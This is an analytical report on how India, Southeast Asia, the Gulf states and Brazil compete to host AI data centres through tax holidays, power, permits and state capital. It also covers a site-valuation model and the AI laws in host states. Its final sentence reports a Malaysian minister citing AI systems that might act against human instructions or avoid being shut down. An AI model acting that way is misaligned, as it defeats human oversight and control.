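When a foreign cloud company uses an Indian data centre owned by its own subsidiary, the tax office has to decide whether the parent pays the subsidiary a fair price, since a low price would shift profit out of India. The Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026) describes a "safe harbour" for these cases. The office accepts the price without dispute if the subsidiary declares an operating profit of at least 15 percent of its operating expense.

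For example, the subsidiary might spend 100 rupees and choose the 22 percent company tax rate in the Income Tax Department's *Tax on income of certain domestic companies* (2026). It would also pay a 10 percent surcharge on the tax and a 4 percent health and education levy on the tax and surcharge combined.

| Item | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Operating cost | 100.00 |
| Profit at 15 percent of cost | 15.00 |
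| Price that the parent pays | 115.00 |
| Income tax, 22 percent of profit | 3.30 |
| Surcharge, 10 percent of the tax | 0.33 |
| Health and education levy, 4 percent | 0.15 |
| **Total tax** | **3.78** |

The tax comes to about 25.2 percent of the profit, or 3.3 percent of the price. A large Indian company that stayed on the ordinary regime would pay 5.24 rupees on the same profit, at the effective rate of 34.94 percent that PwC's *Taxes on corporate income* gives for 2025/26.

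The exemption applies to the parent. If the parent has another 25 rupees of costs and sells the computing service abroad for 200, its profit is 60 rupees, and India taxes none of it. Without the exemption, India might have attributed half of that profit to a permanent establishment in the country. At the 38.22 percent rate that PwC gives for large foreign companies, the tax on those 30 rupees would be about 11.50. The exemption could therefore be worth three times as much as the tax India still collects, or nothing if the parent would never have had a taxable presence there. The parent's home country may also tax the profit, and the global minimum tax of 15 percent could reduce the benefit.

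Depreciation is normally an operating expense, so expensive chips raise the profit that the subsidiary has to declare. Writing off $1 billion of servers over five years adds $200 million a year to its costs. At a 15 percent margin, that adds $30 million to its declared profit and about $7.5 million to its tax. The margin is also less secure than the exemption. It applies for three tax years from 2026–27 and then continues unless the government changes it.

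Coverage of the budget also mentions a much lower tax rate of "about 0.7 percent", but this applied to foreign companies that store electronic components in Indian customs warehouses, not to income from data centres. The budget treated 2 percent of the invoice value as these companies' profit and taxed it at 35 percent, which comes to 0.7 percent of the invoice value. With the surcharge and levy included, the figure would be closer to 0.76 percent for a large company. The rate is relevant to data centres because the components can include server and network parts, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services*. The August law supersedes the rate by exempting this income altogether from 1 October 2026 until March 2041.

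### Tax offers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Brazil

India's tax holiday is longer than those in Southeast Asia, but it exempts the foreign company that uses the data centre and still taxes the Indian company that operates it. The Southeast Asian schemes mostly help the operator.

| Country | Main tax offer | Period |
|---|---|---|
| India | No tax on a qualifying foreign company's income from using Indian data centres | To 31 March 2047 |
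| Indonesia | No corporate income tax for large projects in "pioneer" industries | 5 to 20 years, depending on investment |
| Vietnam | No tax at first, then half the tax due, with a 10 percent rate in place of the usual 20 | 4 years, then 9; the lower rate lasts 15 |
| Malaysia | An extra deduction for capital spending | Up to 10 years |
| Thailand | No corporate income tax for approved projects | Up to 8 years |

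The Indonesian finance ministry's 2020 rules on pioneer industries cover data processing and hosting. A project of at least 500 billion rupiah (about $30 million) could get a full tax holiday for five years, and one of 30 trillion rupiah (a little under $2 billion) for 20 years. The ministry extended the scheme in 2024, but only until the end of 2025, so later projects depend on another extension.

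Laws that Vietnam's National Assembly passed in June 2025 put AI data centres in the country's most favourable tax bracket. Thailand's Board of Investment, which approves projects one at a time, also waives import duty on machinery. Malaysia offers the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme, which dates from the 2022 budget. A company that spends 100 ringgit on qualifying equipment can earn 100 ringgit of profit free of the 24 percent corporate tax, which saves it 24 ringgit on top of the normal deductions for the equipment.

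Several of these schemes are more generous to an operator than India's. The subsidiary in the earlier example would pay no tax on its 15 rupees of profit during a Thai or Indonesian tax holiday, compared with 3.78 rupees in India. India's advantage is how long its promise to the cloud company lasts. It is hard to say which package is better without knowing how a group would divide its profit between the operator and the cloud company.

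The Gulf states have less tax to give up. The UAE had no general corporate tax until 2023, when it introduced one at 9 percent. Saudi Arabia offers multinationals' regional headquarters a zero tax rate for 30 years, but this benefit is not specific to data centres.

Brazil has recently joined the bidding from a weaker position. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks* that high import taxes made large data centres more expensive to build there than elsewhere in the region. On 15 September 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the REDATA law, which cuts taxes on qualifying equipment. Part of the law only removes Brazil's existing disadvantage, so not all of it counts as a concession. Hardware makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so a tax cut when the chips arrive may help a developer more than an exemption on profits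 years later.

REDATA began as a temporary presidential measure in September 2025. In return for its benefits, companies had to reserve at least a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market, use clean electricity, meet a limit on water use and fund research in Brazil. Brazil evidently thought it could set these conditions even though it was a latecomer and its imports were expensive.

### Google and the rivalry between Indian states

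Indian states also compete with one another to host data centres. They control much of what a builder needs, including land and water, as well as some taxes. The most prominent example is Google's project around Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Google announced it in October 2025 as a $15 billion investment, its largest in India.

A state order in India promised Raiden Infotech, a Google company, 220 billion rupees in incentives (about $2.4 billion at 91.5 rupees to the dollar), according to The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). In return, the company is to invest 875 billion rupees ($9.6 billion) in more than 1,000 megawatts of data centres. The incentives equal about a quarter of that investment.

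That share probably overstates the subsidy. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt, so $9.6 billion looks more like the price of the buildings, power and cooling alone. If Google filled the site with AI chips, the incentives would come to only 5 or 6 percent of the total cost, though they would still cost the state the same amount.

Priyank Kharge, a minister in neighbouring Karnataka, called the package "an economic disaster". According to the Deccan Herald's *Andhra Pradesh's Google incentive package is economic disaster*, he listed 25 percent subsidies on land and water, free electricity and a full refund of the state's share of sales tax. Kharge was answering opposition parties that blamed his government for losing the project, so he had a motive to make the winning offer sound reckless.

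But the gap between the two states' offers does seem real. In The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*, a Karnataka official points out that the state's data-centre policy does not waive land prices or state sales tax. The policy offers a five-year exemption from electricity duty and a 10 percent land subsidy on up to ten acres outside the Bengaluru urban district. It also refunds part of the cost of green power, but only up to 12.5 million rupees (less than $140,000), which is too little to matter much to a gigawatt-scale campus.

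Andhra Pradesh had a reason to pay more, because the industry had developed elsewhere. Of the 130 data centres in a 2025 count that Rao reproduces, 49 were in Mumbai and only eight were outside the seven main city regions. Bengaluru, Karnataka's capital, had 15. A state with few data centres to show investors may have to subsidise its first big project heavily, in the hope that others will follow with less help.

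In August 2026 Andhra Pradesh approved another AI data centre near Visakhapatnam, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). The 314-billion-rupee ($3.4 billion) project would create up to 1,000 jobs, which is more than $3 million of investment per job.

Indian states are also competing to host data centres. India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026) describes Gujarat's package of 20-year incentives, faster approvals and green power requirements. Maharashtra, home to Mumbai, offers a permanent exemption from electricity duty.

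### Electricity, land and permits

Tax relief is worth little to a company that cannot get power, as the Takshashila Institution points out about India. The effect of the tax holiday there will depend partly on better grids and easier land purchases. James Mercer, an industry adviser quoted by Osmonbekov, sees American companies moving "toward wherever power shows up first".

The Gulf states have a stronger claim to host AI data centres than India or Southeast Asia. In late 2024 the AI policy publication Transformer reported that Tim Fist, a researcher on AI infrastructure, expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build new power stations quickly because they had recently built many others and had experienced suppliers, plentiful energy and lighter permitting. The UAE can also use its state-owned utilities to add power. In January 2025, for example, the state-owned companies Masdar and EWEC announced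 a solar and battery project to supply one gigawatt around the clock.

Malaysia has concentrated on speed. In 2023 its main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, created a "green lane" that aims to connect data centres to the grid within 12 months, instead of the usual three to four years. For a company that needs capacity quickly, two extra years of operation could easily be worth more than a longer tax holiday.

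Brazil's attraction is cheap electricity. Osmonbekov reports that it costs less than half as much as in the United States and that nearly 87 percent of it comes from renewable sources. Growth in wind and solar power has produced a surplus. But large data centres would need new transmission lines, and officials disagree about whether household bills would rise.

Land is a smaller item in most budgets, but a large campus needs a lot of it in one piece. Telangana Today reports that Andhra Pradesh allotted 480 acres to Adani Infra, Google's local partner. In July 2026, the state added a site for warehouses and light industry to support the project (Peri 2026, *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park*). Telangana Today also reports that the data centre will follow Google's global standards. The company may therefore bring stricter rules than the host would have written, at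 least on matters it cares about.

Singapore, by contrast, restricted new data centres. Companies want to build there without much encouragement because it is rich and has excellent network connections. But it has hardly any room for renewable energy, and data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. When it resumed in 2022, it asked companies to compete on energy efficiency and economic value, and in 2023 it awarded four winning bids a total of about 80 megawatts. In a 2024 plan, it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

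Singapore can demand higher standards because its sites are scarce and it does not need every project. Companies it turns away often look for sites nearby, in the Malaysian state of Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam. Those places have different rules, which limits the effect of Singapore's standards on the region as a whole.

### Public capital and guaranteed customers

The Gulf monarchies can also pay for the data centres. "There's a lot of money just waiting there," the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer. In 2024 Abu Dhabi set up MGX, a state-backed AI investment company, with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX soon joined an alliance that planned to invest up to $100 billion in data centres and their power supply, in the United States and abroad.

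Stargate UAE shows how a Gulf state combines these resources. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced the project in May 2025. G42 is to build a one-gigawatt cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. That promise was aimed at Washington, which licenses the chip exports, rather than at competing bids from Malaysia or India.

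Saudi Arabia concentrated its AI plans in one company, Humain, launched and owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain builds data centres, buys chips and develops models. When it launched in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply chips for up to 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 of its most advanced processors. Foreign companies were already planning data centres in the kingdom, including Amazon, which had committed $5.3 billion.

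A state that owns a data centre takes a different financial risk from one that subsidises a private company. Andhra Pradesh's subsidies to Google come out of the state's budget, and the state gets back only taxes and jobs. When Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund pays for a site, it owns an asset that may earn a return. The Saudi state loses money only if the data centre does badly, but then it could lose a great deal. Because the state is also the regulator, it may be slow to impose a rule that reduces the value of its own company.

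A promise to buy capacity reduces that commercial risk. Abu Dhabi's government set aside 13 billion dirhams, or about $3.5 billion, for a 2025–2027 digital strategy that includes moving all its operations to a cloud under its own control. Its public bodies will therefore be customers even if demand from abroad falls. India has a similar but much smaller programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which among other things subsidises computing time for Indian start-ups and researchers. It received 10 billion rupees, or $109 million, for 2026–27, according to Rao. India's reseller rule guarantees business to Indian intermediaries but does not guarantee the data centre any customers.

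### Announced projects and working data centres

More than half of India's often-quoted $160 billion pipeline was still only planned in February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau counted nearly $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion in announced projects. In the same note, the bureau put the country's existing cloud data-centre capacity at about 1,280 megawatts. Much of that capacity was not built for AI, and the total is only a little more than the computing capacity of the single Amazon–Anthropic campus in Indiana.

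The announced investment is roughly consistent with the official forecast. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $160 billion would buy about 3.6 gigawatts of AI capacity. India expects its total capacity to grow four to five times by 2030, which means adding between 3.8 and 5.1 gigawatts. Ordinary data centres cost less per megawatt than AI ones, so the investment could pay for that growth if companies built nearly everything they have announced.

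Proposed investments may not go ahead. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister claimed proposals worth 32.49 trillion rupees since June 2024, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026). That is about $355 billion across all industries in one state, more than twice the data-centre pipeline of the whole country, and a proposal commits nobody to much. Google's site is more certain because construction has begun, although *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports resistance from residents who fear its effect on the environment. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes three campuses, of which only a first phase is due to open in 2028.

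The Gulf's pipeline of about $153 billion also consists of announced projects, some of them a long way off. Stargate UAE's partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the planned campus, for 2026. In Brazil, Amazon has spent more than $3.8 billion since 2011 and has pledged another $1.8 billion through 2034.

Adding these totals together or ranking the countries by them would be misleading. The totals cover different periods, some include chips while others may not, and a company can announce projects in several countries before deciding which to build first.

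### Do the offers answer one another?

India's 0.7 percent tax on component warehousing is the clearest sign of one national government looking at a rival's rate and setting its own lower. Sitharaman told parliament that the tax would be "much lower than in competing jurisdictions". Finance Ministry sources told Zee Business, in *Budget 2026's 0.7% tax safe harbour for component warehousing*, that the equivalent rate in Vietnam was around 1 percent. But the difference was only about 0.3 rupees on an invoice of 100, and the measure covered warehouses for electronics manufacturers, not data centres.

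The evidence that India introduced its data-centre tax holiday to match offers from Malaysia or the Gulf is weaker. The Press Information Bureau's note justifies the holiday by saying that countries are competing for large investments, but its examples are the United States and China. It does not mention a Malaysian tax holiday or a Gulf offer that India had to match. The scheme's design also suggests that matching those offers was not the main aim, because it responds to Indian court rulings and exempts a different taxpayer from the ones India's neighbours exempt.

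Brazil comes closer. Its import taxes made it more expensive than its neighbours, and its government cut them for data centres. Christopher Torto, head of the data-centre company Ascenty, told Osmonbekov that Brazil "had to do this tax law change" if it wanted a place in the industry. Torto's company stands to gain from the law, but the comparison with other countries was clearly part of the argument for it. However, Brazil was catching up with its rivals, and there is no sign yet that any of them has responded with a better offer.

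The timing of these incentives is weak evidence that governments are competing with each other. Vietnam's new incentives took effect in January 2026, India's tax holiday followed in the February budget, and Gujarat and Brazil acted in August and September. The governments could have been racing each other, or they could all have been responding to the same boom, in which a few American companies plan to spend more than $800 billion in a year. The Thai, Malaysian and Indonesian schemes are older than the boom's most expensive phase and mostly follow those countries' usual practice for favoured industries.

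Competition is easiest to see between the Indian states, where politicians name their rivals and argue about their offers. Yet Karnataka lost a Google project to Andhra Pradesh without matching its offer. Kharge defended the decision by saying that the parties attacking his government for losing the project would have accused it of pushing the state towards bankruptcy if it had offered the same terms.

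## How much incentives count in the choice of a site

A financial model can compare how much a tax holiday, cheap electricity and a fast grid connection are each worth to a company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built one for their June 2026 study to estimate what the same 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and the UAE are the only main bidders in the model, so its results don't directly cover Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

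### How the model works

The model subtracts what the site spends from what it earns over twelve years, discounting future amounts by about 6 percent a year after inflation, roughly a large technology company's cost of capital. A dollar earned a year from now therefore counts as 94 cents. The model then adds a value for the business that remains after year twelve, set at eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total for a US site is about $10 billion.

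The site rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips, which start at $10 an hour and are in use 70 percent of the time. Revenue at full capacity is initially nearly $200 million a month. Rents then fall as better chips appear, and the operator replaces its chips every four years. The operator's costs are hardware, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and tax, all of which it pays from its own cash. The results are an average of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas turbines on site until the connection arrives.

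### What a delay costs

The table gives the main results for a US site. The last column shows the delay that would cost about the same, estimated from the model's results for delays of three, six and twelve months.

| Change | Loss of value | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site opens 18 months late | $877 million | 18 months |
| Site opens a year late | $543 million | 12 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 9 months |
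| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million | just under 6 months |
| Moderate tariff on servers (20 percent, of which buyers bear 60 percent) | $172 million | just under 3 months |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment disappears | $61 million | 1 month |
| Hot climate raises cooling costs | $60 million | 1 month |

Most of the cost of a delay seems to come from discounting. If $10 billion of value arrives a year late, a 6 percent discount rate reduces it by about $570 million, which is close to the model's figure. A company whose capital is more expensive would lose a larger share, about 9 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that a developer with more computing power can build better models sooner and win customers with them. Discounting does not capture that advantage, so a leading developer may care more about speed than the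 table suggests.

Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's US case, so it matters less than many people assume. Land matters even less, since a generous 250-acre plot at average American prices costs $61 million, about 1 percent of the initial investment. At those prices, the 25 percent land subsidy that Kharge criticised in Andhra Pradesh would save only about $15 million.

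Andhra Pradesh's whole package for Google looks more substantial, at about $240 million per 100 megawatts, which is about what a four-month delay would cost. Malaysia's "green lane" aims to shorten the wait for a grid connection by at least two years. If the grid is what holds a project up, that should be worth more than $877 million, the model's estimate of the cost of an 18-month delay.

*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consultancy CRA, estimates that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year sooner, while in the Carnegie model it would pay more than double. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a data centre. CRA assumes a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's figure for an AI site, including its chips, is $44 million. A more expensive site loses more when it stands idle, so the Carnegie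 estimate is the better guide for AI, though the exact multiple depends on how much the chips earn.

### Which countries build fastest

The model measures time to power from project approval, when the company has its main permits and knows where its power will come from.

| Country | Estimated time to power |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
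| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

Most of the other countries take between two and three years. In India, a site that waits for a grid connection takes an estimated 39 months, compared with 30 in the United States. On-site turbines can shorten the wait.

The UAE ranks first overall, with a site there worth 3.5 percent, or $350 million, more than one in the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada follow, India is fifth and Germany is last. The UAE's two-month advantage in speed accounts for only about $120 million of its lead. Low taxes may account for some of the rest.

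Modest changes in how fast a country builds would reorder the top of the list. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster, and the United States would fall from second to fifth if its projects took a year longer.

The ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat separately. In their short-war scenario, projects in the UAE open six months late, construction costs other than computing hardware rise by 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. A site there is then worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States. Their longer-war scenario doubles the delay, the rise in construction costs and the insurance rate, which puts the UAE sixth, with a site worth 7.8 percent less than one in the United States. Even this scenario may understate the loss, because it assumes a 1 percent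 insurance premium, while one estimate put war cover in the Gulf at 5 percent after the fighting began, though that price may not have lasted.

### How far to trust the ranking

Outside the United States, the timelines are the weakest part of the model. For American sites, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used start dates for 20 large projects and added several months because they expected future projects to be slower. Their estimate for the UAE depends largely on a forecast for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two sites built by the company Colt, although several older and smaller Indian projects took only two to three years. They report moderate to low confidence in the non-American estimates.

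They also assume that a site earns the same revenue wherever it is. When they checked cloud prices, prices in most of the countries were within a 10 percent band, but South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, because costs stay the same and the extra money is nearly all profit. A 10 percent difference in prices could therefore outweigh the UAE's whole advantage.

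Other assumptions affect the results for every country. Nobody knows how quickly rents will fall or whether the next generations of chips will be as profitable, and changing the assumed profitability by a few percentage points alters the results considerably. The model also discounts by whole years, so a short delay can push a big chip purchase into the next year and partly offset the loss. This is why a one-year delay does not cost twice as much as a six-month one.

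These problems make the exact ranking doubtful, especially for countries with similar results. They matter less for the finding that a year's delay costs more than most tax or energy incentives are worth, because any expensive asset loses a lot of money by opening late.

### Why India's tax holiday is an exception

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that India's tax holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. That is about as much as a site would gain by opening a year earlier, which seems to contradict their claim that tax matters less than speed.

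The two claims concern different kinds of tax break. The $338 million in the table is the value of typical incentives in American states, which leave the federal tax on profits in place. India's tax holiday exempts a qualifying foreign company's profits from Indian tax for two decades. Such an exemption is worth more when a site earns more, and the model assumes large profits. India's fifth place does not include the holiday, because the government had not put it into effect when the study came out. In an optimistic case, the holiday could lift India above the United States.

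The saving may be smaller in practice. The estimate predates the August changes to the scheme, and American companies still owe US tax on their global profits.

Tax breaks can therefore matter as much as speed if they are large enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues object mainly to the cost, since India may forgo hundreds of millions of dollars per site, while faster approvals would probably cost it less. They also think it unwise to promise a tax exemption for decades when AI may change the economy so much. Their advice is sound for a government that can supply grid power faster, but one that cannot may see a tax break as the only thing it has to offer.

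### What this implies for standards

The model contains no rules on AI safety, export control or security, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a host requires extra guards, background checks and monitoring that cost $10 million a year, enough to pay 100 people $100,000 each. Under the model's assumptions, this would reduce the site's value by about $124 million before tax, or a little over 1 percent. A two-month delay would cost about the same. A government review that delayed the opening by six months would cost $353 million, even if the company passed without changing anything.

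If this is right, a strict rule that costs money but no time would probably rarely drive a company away, while a slow procedure often could. In the earlier example of two hosts, p (how much a host improves its chances by lowering a standard) would be small for the security rule and larger for the review. Governments competing for data centres would therefore probably feel more pressure to shorten or abolish reviews than to weaken requirements. India's August amendment fits this pattern, because it removed two approval steps but kept the duty to file information.

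A review delays a project only if the project has to wait for it. A host could inspect a site's security plans during the two or three years the company spends building and waiting for power, without delaying the opening. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that companies already seek permits at several sites at once while they plan other parts of the project. A review would be most expensive after the chips have arrived, because billions of dollars of hardware would sit unused.

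Rules about who may use the chips could affect a site's value much more than rules about guards. If checks on customers cost a site 5 percent of its revenue, its value would fall by about $850 million, nearly as much as from an 18-month delay. While demand exceeds supply, an operator that turns a customer away can rent the same chips to another and lose little. In a glut it could not do so, and companies would have a strong reason to prefer a host that required fewer checks.

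Two neighbouring countries with similar power prices and timelines may differ in value by less than 1 percent. In that case, even a rule that adds little cost could decide the choice between them.

### Whether a middle power should bid at all

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in the 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* that most middle powers had no good reason to want a data centre. Leicht described four uses for domestic computing power: running AI for sensitive or urgent tasks, running all the AI a country needs, training specialised models, and training models that compete with the best in the world. Each needs different chips, sites and security. Few governments had chosen among them, though most were planning for between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

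A country could instead sell computing power abroad, as oil states sell oil. Leicht noted that a major oil producer in the 2010s controlled about 5 percent of world output, and thought the UAE might reach 5 to 10 percent of world compute if everything went well. The sites planned by the European Union and France would together reach perhaps 2 percent. Smaller sellers would compete with hosts that have cheaper energy and larger sites.

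A reader objected that renting out compute was already profitable and that demand would probably keep growing. Leicht replied that the profits went to efficient operators with long contracts, and that if compute became scarce enough for inefficient operators to make money too, the efficient ones would outbid them for chips. Evidence since then supports the reader's view of demand. Microsoft still could not meet its customers' demand in October 2026, and the Carnegie model uses a high rental price taken from the market in May. But high rents during a shortage do not show that a badly placed site will pay for itself over twelve years.

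Leicht's argument applies most strongly to governments that spend public money on their own data centres, as Saudi Arabia does through Humain, and less to those that only subsidise a company such as Google.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that hosting brings influence as well as rent. A country cannot stockpile AI services as it stockpiles oil, so a country that depends on foreign data centres is in trouble as soon as its access is cut off. They also expect hosts to have more say over the safety tests that models must pass. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, a country where none of those companies operate may lose tax revenue that it cannot replace.

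How much influence a host gains depends partly on who runs its sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. Those companies must obey American law wherever they build, so Washington may have more control over a local site than the host does.

Leicht has since become more positive about hosting. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast, Leicht proposed that countries offer data centres to AI developers in return for guaranteed access to their best models, on the same terms as American customers. No existing deal contained such a promise. To attract developers, a host would have to build a gigawatt of capacity in about one to two years. By the Carnegie estimates, the UAE could perhaps do this, but the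 United Kingdom and South Korea could not, and India would have to supply grid power faster or rely on gas turbines.

The interviewer doubted that such a promise would survive a decision by Washington, which had just restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable model. Leicht answered that the restriction had left American customers without the model too, so it would not have broken a promise of equal access. The promise would protect a host from being treated worse than the American market, but not from a general ban.

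Other middle powers may do better not to host data centres at all. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list jobs and tax revenue among the benefits of hosting but do not estimate either for a typical site. Virginia's tax law requires one job for every $3 million of investment and Illinois's requires one for every $12.5 million, which gives an idea of what legislators thought they could ask for. Andhra Pradesh's forecast for its second site near Visakhapatnam is close to Virginia's ratio. These figures are conditions and forecasts, so the number of people who actually work at the sites could be lower or higher.

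Tax revenue can matter much more, as it does in Loudoun County, but India's scheme should bring in less per site. Suppose an Indian subsidiary owns $3 billion of computing hardware, about what a 100-megawatt site requires, and writes it off over five years. Under the 15 percent profit rule described earlier, the hardware adds roughly $23 million a year to the subsidiary's tax bill. Over twelve years, the added tax is worth about $190 million at the model's discount rate. The foreign cloud company could save more than $500 million over the life of the site.

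On these figures, India would collect well under half of what it gives up, assuming the company would have come without the tax holiday and paid the full tax. If the company would otherwise have built in another country, India has gained $190 million and lost nothing. A government therefore needs to know whether its offer changed the company's decision, but the company has good reason to say that it did.

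### The threat of an American tax

A good bid can still fail because of politics in the supplier state. At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said the administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland to go ahead. He gave no rate or starting date for the tax, did not say which companies would have to pay it, and admitted that officials had not yet heard of the plan.

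Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them". This is hard to reconcile with Washington's earlier policy of encouraging other countries to build on American technology. If a host had accepted American conditions in return for chips, the American companies it hoped to attract could now face a penalty for locating there.

The president may not have the power to impose the tax, since only Congress can levy federal taxes (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Trump did not say whether he planned to ask Congress or use existing executive powers. The US government can already stop a foreign project by refusing to license the chips.

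A fairly small tax would change the ranking. A tax of 3.5 percent of a site's value would cancel the UAE's lead over the United States, and one of about 5 percent would cancel the estimated saving from India's tax holiday. Even a tax that never becomes law can make a foreign site less attractive. If a company saw a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of the site's value, its expected loss would be 2 percent of that value, or about $200 million, which is more than a three-month delay would cost.

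Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) asked whether the threatened tax could hit India's $160 billion data-centre pipeline, which includes projects by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. IANS's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties* (2026) reported on 23 November that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had defended building abroad, arguing that services for businesses and consumers have to run close to their customers. His argument is less convincing for chatbots, which can run farther away, than for services to customers whose own laws require local data storage.

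Companies will have more reason to build abroad if American communities keep refusing data centres. Bragg cites a count in which voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures up to November 2026. Trump urged communities to accept the sites and demand payment from the developers.

A law on permits could affect foreign bids for longer than the threatened tax. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up large energy projects and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will be penalized*). In the Carnegie model, the United States overtakes the UAE if US projects open nine months sooner. A bill that sped up projects by that much would draw investment away from foreign hosts without penalising anyone for building there.

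## Whether host governments have loosened their own rules

There is little sign that governments competing for AI data centres have repealed AI safety rules to win them, but most had few such rules to repeal. Argentina comes closest to offering deregulation to attract data centres, but its president has promised to avoid writing new rules rather than to scrap old ones. Governments have moved in both directions on environmental rules, which are older. India has declined to create an environmental category for data centres, while Singapore and Malaysia have added conditions as power and water ran short.

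### AI law in the main host states

Of the eight main bidders in Asia and the Gulf, only Vietnam has a general AI law in force, which its National Assembly passed in December 2025. KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026) describes it as the first standalone AI law in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Malaysia and Thailand have draft laws, and the other five rely mainly on voluntary guidance.

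| Country | Main AI law or policy | Status | Reports of AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Governance guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary | National database proposed |
| UAE | Charter of principles, 2024 | Voluntary | No general duty |
| Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles, 2023 | Voluntary | No general duty |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Draft | Mandatory under the draft |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular, 2023 | Voluntary | No general duty |
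| Thailand | Principles for an AI law, 2025 | Draft | Included in the draft |
| Vietnam | AI law, 2025 | In force since March 2026 | Mandatory for serious incidents |
| Singapore | Model frameworks, the latest from January 2026 | Voluntary | No general duty for AI |

Some of these countries have binding rules on narrower matters, such as India's requirement that online platforms label AI-generated media. But none of the eight appears to have a binding rule for training runs above a certain size, or an AI law that makes data-centre operators check who rents their chips. South Korea, which also wants data centres, does regulate large training runs. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets extra safety requirements for models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, about the scale of a recent leading language model.

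The timing gives only weak support to the idea that competition for data centres led governments to take a voluntary approach. Singapore published its first voluntary framework for AI in 2019, the year it stopped approving new data centres, so it is unlikely to have kept its AI rules soft to attract them. India's guidelines are harder to separate from the bidding, because they came out three months before the budget that proposed the tax holiday. Their stated reasoning is that existing laws already cover many of the risks and that early regulation could hold back innovation, a view shared by many governments that aren't competing for data centres.

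### Malaysia's draft law

Malaysia is the most informative case because it has attracted heavy data-centre investment and is now replacing voluntary guidelines with binding law. Its National AI Office opened a consultation on an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, reports that the office was worried about inconsistent standards across sectors.

The bill would sort AI systems into three tiers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). It would ban systems built or used with the intent to cause harm. High-risk systems, which could cause unintended harm, would need risk assessments, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Low-risk systems would face lighter requirements. The bill defines harm as death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty or a breach of any written law.

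Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to report AI incidents, including near misses. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in November that the reports would help the government find patterns of risk, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The government is also setting up an AI Safety Institute to test systems. Gobind has given a reason for the bill that few governments have given for an AI law. He considers it a reasonable response to AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported in October.

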